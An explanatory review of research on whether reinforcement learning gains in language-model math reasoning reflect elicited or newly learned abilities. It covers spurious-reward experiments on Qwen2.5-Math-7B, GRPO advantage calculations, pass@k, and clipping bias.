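# Elicitation or Learning: What Gains in AI Reasoning After Reinforcement Learning Show

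## What it means to elicit an ability and to learn one

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on a simulated coin toss. The model's accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the same training rewarded correct answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces a response, a program or a person scores it, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL has become a central method for improving how language models work through mathematics and programming problems. The obvious explanation of its success, that rewards pick out the ways of reasoning that work from those the model tries, does not apply to the coin-toss experiment, because random rewards carry no information about which ones work. Whatever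 improved the answers in that experiment was either in the model beforehand or came from the way the training algorithm acted on it.

Elicitation means making a model use more reliably an ability it already had. Learning means gaining an ability it lacked, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as lacking one. The distinction matters in practice because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a little data and computing power may be enough to bring out a latent ability. People with few resources could then do it, whereas an ability that training has to add is harder to obtain. A developer who finds that a model cannot do something dangerous has found out little if a short training run would change the result.

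### Before reinforcement learning starts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets those probabilities by having the model predict text from a very large collection, mostly from the web. Developers often finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses selected data rich in mathematics and code. Mid-training is short but can matter a good deal. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of one model, one saved at the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one saved 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The earlier copy scored 2.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems, and the later one scored 13.5%.

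A model that has only been pretrained continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Researchers have applied RL both after SFT and directly to pretrained models. The term "base model" means the model before the RL under study, even if it has already been fine-tuned.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and sets the reward. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it runs the code against tests. The program usually ignores the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right number by luck gets the same reward as one with a sound derivation.

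Most of the experiments use fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen family includes Qwen2.5-Math, a line specialised in mathematics. The coin-toss result comes from the seven-billion-parameter version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama is Meta's general-purpose family. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, makes the OLMo models and also publishes their training data, so researchers can look up what text the models were trained on.

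The tests are mostly sets of mathematics questions. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. MATH-500, the test that produced the figures of 21.4 and 29.1 points, is a 500-question subset of MATH, a larger collection of competition problems. AMC questions come from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, and AIME questions come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest that strong AMC entrants qualify for. Each year's AIME set has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by more than three points.

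### One step of GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the most common RLVR algorithm in these studies. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its language model for mathematics. The "group" is a set of responses to the same question.

Take one question and let the model answer it eight times. Each response, reasoning included, is a rollout, and since sampling involves chance the eight will differ. Say that two of them reach the right answer. The checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The group's average reward is then 2/8 = 0.25, and its standard deviation, the measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each rollout gets an advantage:

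advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

The advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about 1.73, for a correct rollout and (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58, for a wrong one. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts somewhat more probable and the tokens of the six wrong ones somewhat less probable, in proportion to the advantages. It then moves on to other questions and fresh rollouts. Real runs use larger groups. Shao and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per question, and DeepSeek drew 64.

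Much of this debate goes back to this calculation. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the algorithm rewards a rollout for being better than the model's other attempts, however good or bad those are. A rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one (a single correct rollout among eight would have an advantage of about 2.65). Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the answer. If the correct rollouts happen to use a particular phrase or layout, the update strengthens that too.

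If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the question contributes no update. This applies to questions the model always solves and to questions it always fails. If the model solves a question in 2% of attempts, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 will, and the training run may well end before there is a success to reinforce.

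### Counting attempts

Ordinary accuracy scores one attempt per question. To see what else a model can produce, researchers sample several and use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If training raised the chance per attempt to 50%, pass@100 would rise only from 87% to nearly 100%. One would expect a large gain at one attempt and a small gain at many if training had made an existing ability more reliable.

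The formula applies to one question at a time, so using it with a benchmark average can mislead. A model that scores 2% on a benchmark might solve each question once in fifty tries on average, which gives a pass@100 of 87%. Or it might always solve the same 2% of questions and never the rest, which gives a pass@100 of 2%. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the first, RL can sample correct answers to reinforce on many more questions.

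Pass@k is meant to estimate coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives to correct complete solutions. It is imperfect, mainly because of guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Models do not guess like that, but the risk is real enough that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read through a sample of the reasoning by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the paper that made pass@k central to this debate. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

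### Four states of a base model

A low score before training is compatible with quite different conditions of the model.

A better prompt may be enough to elicit an ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt, and 64.4% when Shao and colleagues made it begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", with no additional training. The model couldn't run Python, so it wrote the code and then predicted the output. The effect depends on the model. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

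A model can also be in a state where no obvious prompt helps, yet correct solutions turn up now and then among many samples. RL is well suited to this case, and the gains can be spectacular without anything new having entered the model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why with a standard result. Many RL methods maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible outcome under that objective gives each response y the probability

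q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is its probability under the base model and R(y) its reward. Training, on this account, multiplies what was there. Let correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and let β be 0.2. The odds of a correct response then grow by a factor of e⁵, about 148, which turns a success rate of 2% into one of 75%. A success rate of one in a billion becomes one in about seven million, and no test would register the difference. The formula describes an ideal endpoint, and the penalty is optional (Shao and colleagues trained without it), so it does not set a limit on what RL can do. It does show that the size of a gain is poor evidence of learning.

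How rare a behaviour can be and still be picked up during reinforcement learning depends on the run. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular line of film dialogue. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line, picked up the behaviour after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did, but it is also a much smaller model, so rarity may not be the only reason.

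Some models can carry out each step of a solution when asked for that step alone, but their samples contain no complete solutions. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, calls this condition "composition-limited". If no reasonable number of samples contained the combination before training and most contain it afterwards, "learning" seems a better word than "elicitation", because putting steps in the right order is itself an ability. Opinions can reasonably differ, since someone who thinks of an ability as the sum of its parts will say that training only brought it out.

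Finally, a component may be missing altogether. All-or-nothing rewards are then of little use because, as in the GRPO calculation, no rollout succeeds and so none stands out. After Clay and colleagues trained models to avoid the film line, bringing its probability close to zero, RL with the same reward failed completely. They report that RL can overcome this with a denser reward, based on how many single-character edits separate the model's output from the target, so that one failed attempt can score higher than another. This is a counterexample to the claim that RL can only amplify, though a somewhat special one, since a reward that measures the distance to a target provides a lot of information about the target. For most reasoning problems no such measure is readily available, and developers supply missing components by other means, such as more mid-training or SFT on solutions from a stronger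 model.

That last option is a reason to separate the question of elicitation from the choice of training method. Li and Liu argue that SFT may add an ability when the model imitates solutions it could never have produced, while RL that stays close to the base model may only change how likely the model is to produce solutions it already could. They are objecting to the way people sometimes describe SFT as mere imitation and RL as discovery.

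### Where the line falls

Training elicited an ability if a better prompt or more samples would have drawn it from the base model. The model learned the ability if the base model could not produce it with a stated set of prompts and a stated number of attempts. Whether a gain counts as learning therefore depends on which prompts and how many attempts are chosen.

Whether a model appears to have an ability depends partly on how many attempts it is given. A model that solves a question once in a thousand tries has about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (its pass@10) and about a 63% chance in a thousand (its pass@1,000). A researcher who draws only ten samples will usually report that the ability was absent and that training created it, when a thousand samples would more often than not have shown that it was already there. Allowing unlimited attempts doesn't solve the problem.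 Yue and colleagues note that if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. By that standard, no training could ever teach anything. Li and Liu therefore speak of "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can produce in practice within finite budgets, which they define relative to the base model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the computing budget. No value of k is a natural stopping point, but a sensible choice would be proportional to the number of rollouts used in the training run, since a run of that size could reinforce whatever it could find by sampling.

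The choice of prompts shifts the line between elicitation and learning just as much, and less predictably. An RL run that took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64% would look like a respectable gain to someone who had tried only the default prompt, and like no gain to someone who had tried the sentence about Python. There is no end to the prompts worth trying, and some that work are hard to anticipate. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the best prompt found for this model was meaningless placeholder text of the kind typesetters use, which raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default. One prompt that works is enough to show that the ability was already there, but no number of failed prompts can prove that it was learned, because another prompt might have worked.

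Two models with the same score before training can also gain very different amounts from it. Mao and colleagues found two copies of an OLMo model, saved at different points of its training, that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. They gave both the same RL with rewards for correct answers. The best run from one copy reached 8.5%, and the best from the other reached 55%. They therefore measure what they call reachability, the highest expected score that a specified set of training procedures can attain from a given starting point within a given budget. Reachability captures differences that accuracy before training misses, but it doesn't separate eliciting an ability from learning one. An ability that a short training run can bring out counts as reachable even if no prompt can bring it out, and whether the model already "had" that ability depends partly on how one uses the word.

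Donoway and colleagues try to get away from behaviour and count information. In their scheme the model meets n training examples one at a time. For each, one records how improbable the model found the correct label just before training on it (the negative logarithm of the probability, which gives a number of bits). From the total one subtracts n times the average cost of a fresh example under the finished model:

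excess description length = (sum of first-sight costs) − n × (final test cost)

The remainder estimates how much usable information the training put into the parameters. It should be small for an ability that a handful of examples can unlock, and large for one that training has to build up piece by piece. The paper develops the measure on toy models for supervised training, where every example has a label, so applying it to RL would take further work. The underlying idea still applies, since a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per rollout, and a reward decided by coin toss provides no information about which answers are right.

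### Transfer

Transfer is a gain on one kind of task after training on another. A model that had only memorised solutions, or adapted to the quirks of one test, should not improve elsewhere, so transfer can indicate real learning, though it does not always. For example, training on mathematics might give a model a general skill, such as checking a conclusion against its premises, which it then applies to physics or law.

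But the result fits elicitation equally well. Suppose the base model can already reason about physics but often gets answers wrong because it rambles or jumps to a conclusion without working through the steps. Training on mathematics makes it work through the steps and finish properly. These habits help in every subject, so its physics score rises too, even though it knows no more physics than before.

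In an example from *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek ran GRPO only on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, and the model also improved on all the other benchmarks in the evaluation, including Chinese-language ones. The report also compared the model before and after RL when it could sample several answers. Majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer, did better after training, but pass@k did not. *DeepSeekMath* interpreted the improvement as RL moving correct responses up from among the model's likely candidates "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

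That comparison covered only GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks with the kind of question the model had trained on in RL, so it leaves open what happened on the others. There is still another reason to suspect elicitation on those. The RL started from a fine-tuned model, and the researchers deliberately left the rest of the fine-tuning questions out of the RL phase, so the model had already trained on the other subjects before RL began. Deciding between the two readings would require giving the base model better prompts and many attempts on the subjects left out of RL, then measuring how much of the gain remained.

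## Random and wrong rewards that raised Qwen's maths scores

The coin-toss run was one of five that Shao and colleagues did to find out how little information a reward could carry and still make training helpful. All five started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used GRPO and drew questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems with known answers. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at every step the model answered 64 questions 16 times each. The runs differed in what earned a response a reward of 1 instead of 0.

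| Reward | A response earns 1 if | MATH-500 after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its final answer matches the known one | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a wrong answer that the base model favoured | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin lands heads | 70.8% | 21.4 |
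| Format | it has a non-empty answer box, whatever the box contains | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%. Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, and the new abstract still includes the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 points. The other three figures come from the original June 2025 version.

For the incorrect reward, the researchers labelled every training question by majority vote and kept only the questions on which the vote had picked a wrong answer. The model therefore trained on questions it usually got wrong, and it earned rewards for giving that wrong answer.

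The order of the lower rows depends on when training stops. After 150 steps the format run scored 71.4% and the random run 65.0%, but by step 300 the random run was ahead. Random rewards worked more slowly than the others. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points, after a period of drift with no clear direction, when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%. At 0.1%, a group of 16 rollouts contains a reward only about 1.6% of the time, so on average only one of the 64 questions in a step changed the model. When the chance was zero, all rollouts in a group received the same reward and the score did not change.

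### How wrong the wrong labels were

There is a simple way to express how much a faulty reward still reveals about correctness. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic answer-checking, use the quantity

J = 1 − (share of wrong responses rewarded) − (share of correct responses refused)

A perfect checker has a J of 1. Rewarding responses by coin toss gives a J of zero, even if the coin is biased, because correct and wrong responses are equally likely to be rewarded. If the labels are all wrong, every correct response goes unrewarded and some wrong ones earn a reward, so J is negative. One theoretical analysis in the survey predicts drift when J is zero and collapse when it is negative. A gain of 21.4 points from coin tosses is therefore surprising, and a gain of 24.1 points from wrong labels is even more so. But the analysis assumes that the chance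 of a reward error depends only on whether the response is correct, which isn't true when the labels are the model's own most common wrong answers.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels might help. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so a response that reaches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. To earn the reward, a response must end in an answer that the checking program can find, so the incorrect reward also encourages correct formatting.

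Zhu and Kang (2026) found a more mundane reason in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Some of the "incorrect" labels were correct, including eight of the 20 they checked by hand. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, had a second model compare the labels against the list, and removed 16.4% of the data.

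When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining data, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a run with correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. In the original experiment, the gap on MATH-500 was 5.0 points. The run with wrong labels also did no better than a run that rewarded only the format, which supports the second suggestion above.

Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings on learning from bad labels are invalid. The correction matters for the incorrect reward, although some of the wider gap may come from their also using a learning rate ten times as high. The correction doesn't affect the coin-toss result, because coin tosses use no labels.

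In the same paper, Zhu and Kang gave each question a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its "answer", and the model's scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below where they had started. This result is compatible with the coin-toss experiment because the two methods reward different responses. A coin toss is as likely to reward a correct response as a wrong one, whereas a random label almost never rewards a correct response, and any response it does reward is usually wrong.

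### Other models and a newer test

Shao and colleagues repeated the five runs on eight more models, and most of the effect disappeared. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0% on MATH-500, gained substantially only from correct rewards, as did a fine-tuned version of it. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained from the informative rewards and stayed flat or declined with the others. The general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B showed clear gains from every reward except the random one.

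That last exception fits an experiment by Lv and colleagues, included in Gupta and Joshi's survey. With the rewards inverted on 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500. With 50% inverted, which brings J to zero, training produced no gain. The large gain from random rewards is therefore a finding about Qwen2.5-Math, the mathematics line, more than about Qwen in general. Even within that line, the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model took over 100 steps to respond to random rewards and gained only 4.9 points on AMC.

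OLMo models can sometimes benefit from random rewards. Mao and colleagues tried them on an OLMo-2 model of the same size at many points of its training, with synthetic arithmetic as the task. At the checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting level of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. At other points of mid-training, the average effect was as low as a loss of 11.8 points. Because the results vary so much, we can infer little about the OLMo family from one flat curve for a finished model, or about any model from one good run with random rewards.

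The gains depend on the test as well as the model. On AIME 2024, correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.3 points, and random and incorrect rewards each raised it by 10.2. Most of the gain from spurious rewards did not carry over to AIME 2025, which dates from after the training data of all these models ended. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing, even though they averaged over eight attempts, because each contest is so short.

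Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 questions are less similar to Qwen's pretraining data, which leaves less for spurious rewards to bring out. Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included many of the older questions themselves, including those in MATH-500. Under either explanation, the spurious gains would come from what was already in the model before reinforcement learning.

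### Code that never runs

Even with its default prompt and before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its responses on MATH-500, again without being able to run it. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. One of their examples asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model writes a short, correct program that applies the distance formula, gives the output as 10.816653826391969, which is right to the last digit, and correctly concludes that the answer is 3√13.

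Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time. The paper gives two figures for responses in words alone, 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

The researchers conjecture that the model's habit of writing code came from pretraining data containing many worked solutions with code. The model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in a familiar problem, but it stopped writing code when they retold the problem as a different story. The conjecture is plausible, but the pretraining data are not public.

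During training, the share of responses containing code rose to around 90% within the first 15 steps for most of the rewards. With random rewards, it rose more gradually and eventually reached 95.6%. With correct rewards, it rose sharply at first, then fell as the model became more accurate when reasoning in words.

To see how much of the improvement came with the change of method, Shao and colleagues divided the test questions into four groups by whether the model used code before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they accounted for 78.7%.

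The same analysis helps to explain the other models' results. Llama and OLMo2-7B wrote no code, so they had no such habit to strengthen. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, but only 39.9% of those were right, against 61.5% of its responses in words. Questions on which it stopped using code accounted for 93.9% of its improvement. Writing more code helps only some models, so a reward that strengthens a model's existing habits will help only if those habits are good ones. Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthen these habits through clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can change the model.

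More frequent code alone would explain roughly half of the random run's gain. If training had only raised the share of responses with code from 65.0% to 95.6%, and accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the overall score would have risen ten points to about 59.5% (0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0). Either code helps more on the questions that the model used to answer in words, or the training also improved something else.

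### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding Python

Code use and accuracy might be correlated only because of the kinds of questions the model tends to answer with code. Shao and colleagues therefore changed the amount of code directly, in three ways.

One was the forced opening about Python, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points without training and hurt Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It also raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model by 24.2 points, and it cost Llama3.2-3B-Instruct 28.6 and Qwen2.5-7B 19.4. These signs are mostly what the accuracies with and without code would lead one to expect. (Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception. It wrote no code by itself, and yet it went from 3.0% to 13.0%.)

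Next, they trained models with a reward for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers, and its accuracy rose at least as much as with the forced opening. The other models improved little. This reward didn't depend on the mathematics, so the result is good evidence that a change of method alone can produce a gain as large as those reported in many RLVR papers.

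The final experiment excluded code by rewarding a response only if it satisfied the original reward and avoided the word "python". If the spurious gains came only from code, they should have disappeared. The gain from the format reward disappeared. With the incorrect reward, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, and the gains on AMC and AIME shrank but persisted. Training with correct answers still worked without code. The fine-tuned OLMo2 model wrote code in 98.0% of its responses but was bad at it. Format and incorrect rewards had lowered its score, but with code excluded they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

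The forced opening and the "python" reward show that code reasoning causes higher scores in Qwen2.5-Math. The ban shows that code reasoning is only one of several behaviours that spurious rewards can bring out. Shao and colleagues identified another by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math, which is prone to repeating itself, for any response in which no string occurs more than ten times. This also raised its scores on MATH-500 and AMC, and again did little for other models. A model stuck in a loop never reaches an answer, so stopping the loops helps even if the reasoning is no better.

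Most of the random run's 21.4-point gain therefore counts as elicitation, since the forced opening added 15.0 points without any training and the meaningless placeholder text added even more.

### Subtracting the random run

If random rewards produce 21.4 points and correct rewards 29.1, the difference of 7.7 looks like the value of knowing the right answers. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, objects that this difference mixes two effects. A majority vote needs no answer key, yet it also does better than a coin. Gao therefore puts the majority-vote run between the other two. Let F be the score of the frozen base model, and R, M and T the scores after training with random, majority-vote and correct ("true") rewards. Then

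T − F = (R − F) + (M − R) + (T − M)

This holds for any four numbers, since R and M cancel. With the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 it becomes

78.5 − 49.4 = (70.8 − 49.4) + (76.5 − 70.8) + (78.5 − 76.5)

29.1 = 21.4 + 5.7 + 2.0

About 74% of the gain also appeared when the reward carried no information, and another 20% appeared when the reward favoured the base model's own most common answers. Only 7% required the answer key. That 7% is 2.0 points on MATH-500, or ten of its 500 questions, and could easily be chance, since the standard error of a single score near 78% on a test of that size is about 1.8 points.

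Gao's names for the three terms, "null", "elicitation" and "reward design", are misleading for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the null term is by far the largest and, judging by the evidence about code, consists mostly of elicitation. The names come from a simulator that Gao built, in which random rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The simulator describes each problem by a single number, the probability that the model's most common answer is correct. It doesn't represent working methods, such as writing code, that training could spread from one problem to all the others. Random rewards would therefore be expected to have almost no effect in the simulator, and it can't be used to explain why they had such a large effect in the real runs.

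The simulator does illustrate when a majority vote helps. If the most common answer is right on 80% of problems, training on the vote adds 11.6 points, and the answer key adds only 0.7 more. If it is right on 35%, training on the vote lowers the score by 5.3 points because it reinforces mistakes, and the answer key adds 34.8 relative to the vote. Gao decided in advance to test whether the answer key helped strong and weak models equally, allowing an interaction of up to 3 points. The test failed clearly, with an interaction of 8.9. The 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore cannot be applied to a different model, or presumably to a harder test on which the majority is more often wrong.

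Gao also ran GRPO on two small models for 80 steps and tested them on 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 44% before training, 44% after random rewards, 48% after majority-vote rewards and 58% after correct rewards. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 50%, 48%, 46% and 52%, in the same order. Gao interprets these results as confirming the simulator, including its prediction that voting helps a strong model and harms a weak one. But the evidence for that prediction is small. Compared with random rewards, voting gave Qwen two more correct answers and Llama one fewer. Llama, which Gao treats as the weaker model, also scored higher than Qwen before training.

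The null result for random rewards is more interesting, though Gao's runs were short and, unlike those of Shao and colleagues, included a penalty for moving away from the base model. The result is at least a reason to measure the first term of the subtraction again for each model and training set-up.

### What a matching gain leaves open

Even if random rewards had raised the model's score exactly as much as correct rewards did, the correct rewards could still have taught the model something. Subtracting one score from the other compares only the final results, and two runs can reach similar scores in different ways.

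There is some evidence that these two did. The four groups of questions, sorted by whether the model used code before and after 150 steps of training, show where the extra correct answers came from. At that point, the run with random rewards answered 78 more of the 500 questions correctly than the base model did, and the run with correct rewards answered 144 more.

| Before → after | Random: questions | Random: extra correct answers | Correct rewards: questions | Correct rewards: extra correct answers |
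|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | −9 | 165 | +14 |
| Code → words | 57 | +7 | 160 | +32 |
| Words → code | 142 | +64 | 72 | +36 |
| Words → words | 33 | +16 | 103 | +62 |

In the random run, switching from words to code supplied 64 of the 78 extra correct answers, and the model became slightly worse on questions where it used code both before and after training. With correct rewards, the same switch supplied a quarter of the gain. The largest part came from questions that the model answered in words both times, and it used code less often after training than before. Shao and colleagues take the improvement in words as a sign that the model was learning something real. They may be right, but the model may also have become more reliable at reasoning it could already do. The counts do show that correct rewards improved the model in a different way from random rewards, not just faster.

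The choice of test can also hide differences between rewards. If changing its method is enough for a model to solve most of the questions on which it can still improve, any reward that causes the change will raise its score nearly as much as a reward based on the answer key. On AIME 2025, where a change of method apparently helped less, the gains differed more between rewards.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the model. Mao and colleagues studied an OLMo-2 model that scored 2.5% on synthetic arithmetic at the end of ordinary pretraining. Random rewards raised that score by 4.3 points on average, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5. Almost the entire gain for this checkpoint depended on correct answers, whereas results from Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone might suggest that RL hardly needs them.

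A comparison by Zhu and Kang bears more directly on learning because they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B several attempts per question. The model trained on wrong labels beat the base model when each had a single attempt, but fell behind by up to 6.1 points when they had more. The model trained on correct labels stayed ahead of the base model and every other run, by 4.6 to 16.6 points. So training on wrong labels made the model more consistent, but it lost some problems it could previously solve with luck. Training on correct labels seems to have extended what the model could solve within the number of attempts allowed, though the base model might still catch up with more attempts.

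A gap between correct and random rewards doesn't prove learning either. If the OLMo checkpoint could already solve many of the problems once in forty tries, correct rewards would have made those rare successes common, and random rewards would not. Elicitation could then explain the whole 75-point difference. Comparing pass@k before and after training would settle the question, but Mao and colleagues leave that test to future work.

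In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers use spurious rewards as a control whenever they test a new RL method. This control can show whether a gain depended on the information in the reward, but not whether the ability was new.

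## Why a random reward can improve a model

A coin-toss reward penalises correct responses as often as it rewards them, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing accuracy does not explain why the model improves. It already answers about half of the test questions correctly, so many of the rewarded responses are correct, and GRPO makes them more likely. But many of the penalised responses are also correct, and GRPO makes them less likely. Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and the coin lands heads for eight of the 16. Each rollout that got heads then has an advantage of +1, and each that got tails has −1. On average, six of the correct rollouts get +1 and six get −1, so the upward and downward pushes cancel, as they do for the four wrong rollouts.

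Mao and colleagues prove that when a fair coin toss decides each reward, the average gradient (the direction in which training moves the model's parameters) is zero for any fixed set of responses. Turning every head into a tail reverses all the advantages in a group, and the reversed tosses are just as likely as the original ones, so the gradients cancel on average.

Random rewards can change a model even if the pushes they give it average zero. A training run gets only one sequence of random rewards, which may happen to push the model in one direction. The model then samples its next rollouts from that new position, so a chance shift can last. The average over many runs can also move, because equal pushes up and down change a probability by different amounts. If a behaviour has a 20% chance of occurring, raising or lowering the logarithm of its odds by 1 makes the chance about 40% or about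 8%, which averages 24%. If the behaviour starts at 80%, the same pushes bring the average down to 76%. In this example, noise moves good and bad behaviours alike towards even odds, which gives no reason to expect better mathematics. An explanation of the gains has to identify either something that gives the noise a useful direction or a reason why so many directions improve the model.

### How clipping could strengthen existing habits

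Shao and colleagues look for the direction in GRPO's clipping rule, which comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization. Training often uses one batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first of these, the model no longer gives each token the probability it had when the model sampled it. Let ρ be the current probability divided by the probability at sampling time, and let A be the advantage of the rollout. Each token then contributes

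min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

to the quantity that training increases. The clip function leaves ρ alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

If A is positive and ρ has passed 1.2, the expression stays at 1.2 × A however much further ρ rises, so the token gets no further push upwards. If A is negative and ρ has dropped below 0.8, the push downwards stops in the same way. Pushes back towards the starting probability always go through. When a coin decides the sign of A, this gives:

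| Current ratio ρ | Push if A is positive | Push if A is negative | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | up | down | zero |
| Above 1.2 | none | down | down |

On this account, clipping holds every token near its old probability, but unevenly, because no probability can exceed 1. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 to pass its upper limit, which is impossible. It can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where the average push is upwards. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so it passes the upper limit after a rise of only 0.004, and the average push is then downwards. Clipping therefore restrains the rare token in both directions, but restrains the common token only from falling. Each new batch sets new limits around the current probabilities, so the effect can build up.

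The upper limit never constrains a token whose probability is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Below that, the permitted rise is proportional to the token's probability, so a token at 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while a token at 0.02 can rise by only 0.004.

The bias depends on what the model already tends to write, not on whether the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses and did better with code than without, so writing code more often raises its score. In a model without a helpful habit, the same bias would have no benefit or do harm. The argument therefore explains both the gain and the large differences between models.

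If clipping supplies the direction, switching it off should remove the gain, but the evidence from Shao and colleagues is mixed. A few of their runs without clipping still reached high scores, as Mao and colleagues note. Whether a run did so depended on its seed, the number that fixes its random draws. Clipping could therefore make a gain more dependable without being necessary for it.

### Measuring the clipping bias

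Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the argument on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using training settings based on the original experiment's. They found that clipping was rare, with the ratio exceeding the upper limit for about 0.1% of tokens on average and never for more than 0.2%. From this rate, the learning rate and the length of the responses, they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

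The correction from clipping can still matter despite its small size, because it need not average zero as the larger, random part does. Random pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the sum of steady pushes grows in direct proportion. A steady push one-seventeenth as large would catch up after 17², or about 290, updates, and the original runs lasted 300 steps. This estimate overstates the effect of clipping, because not all of the correction points the same way.

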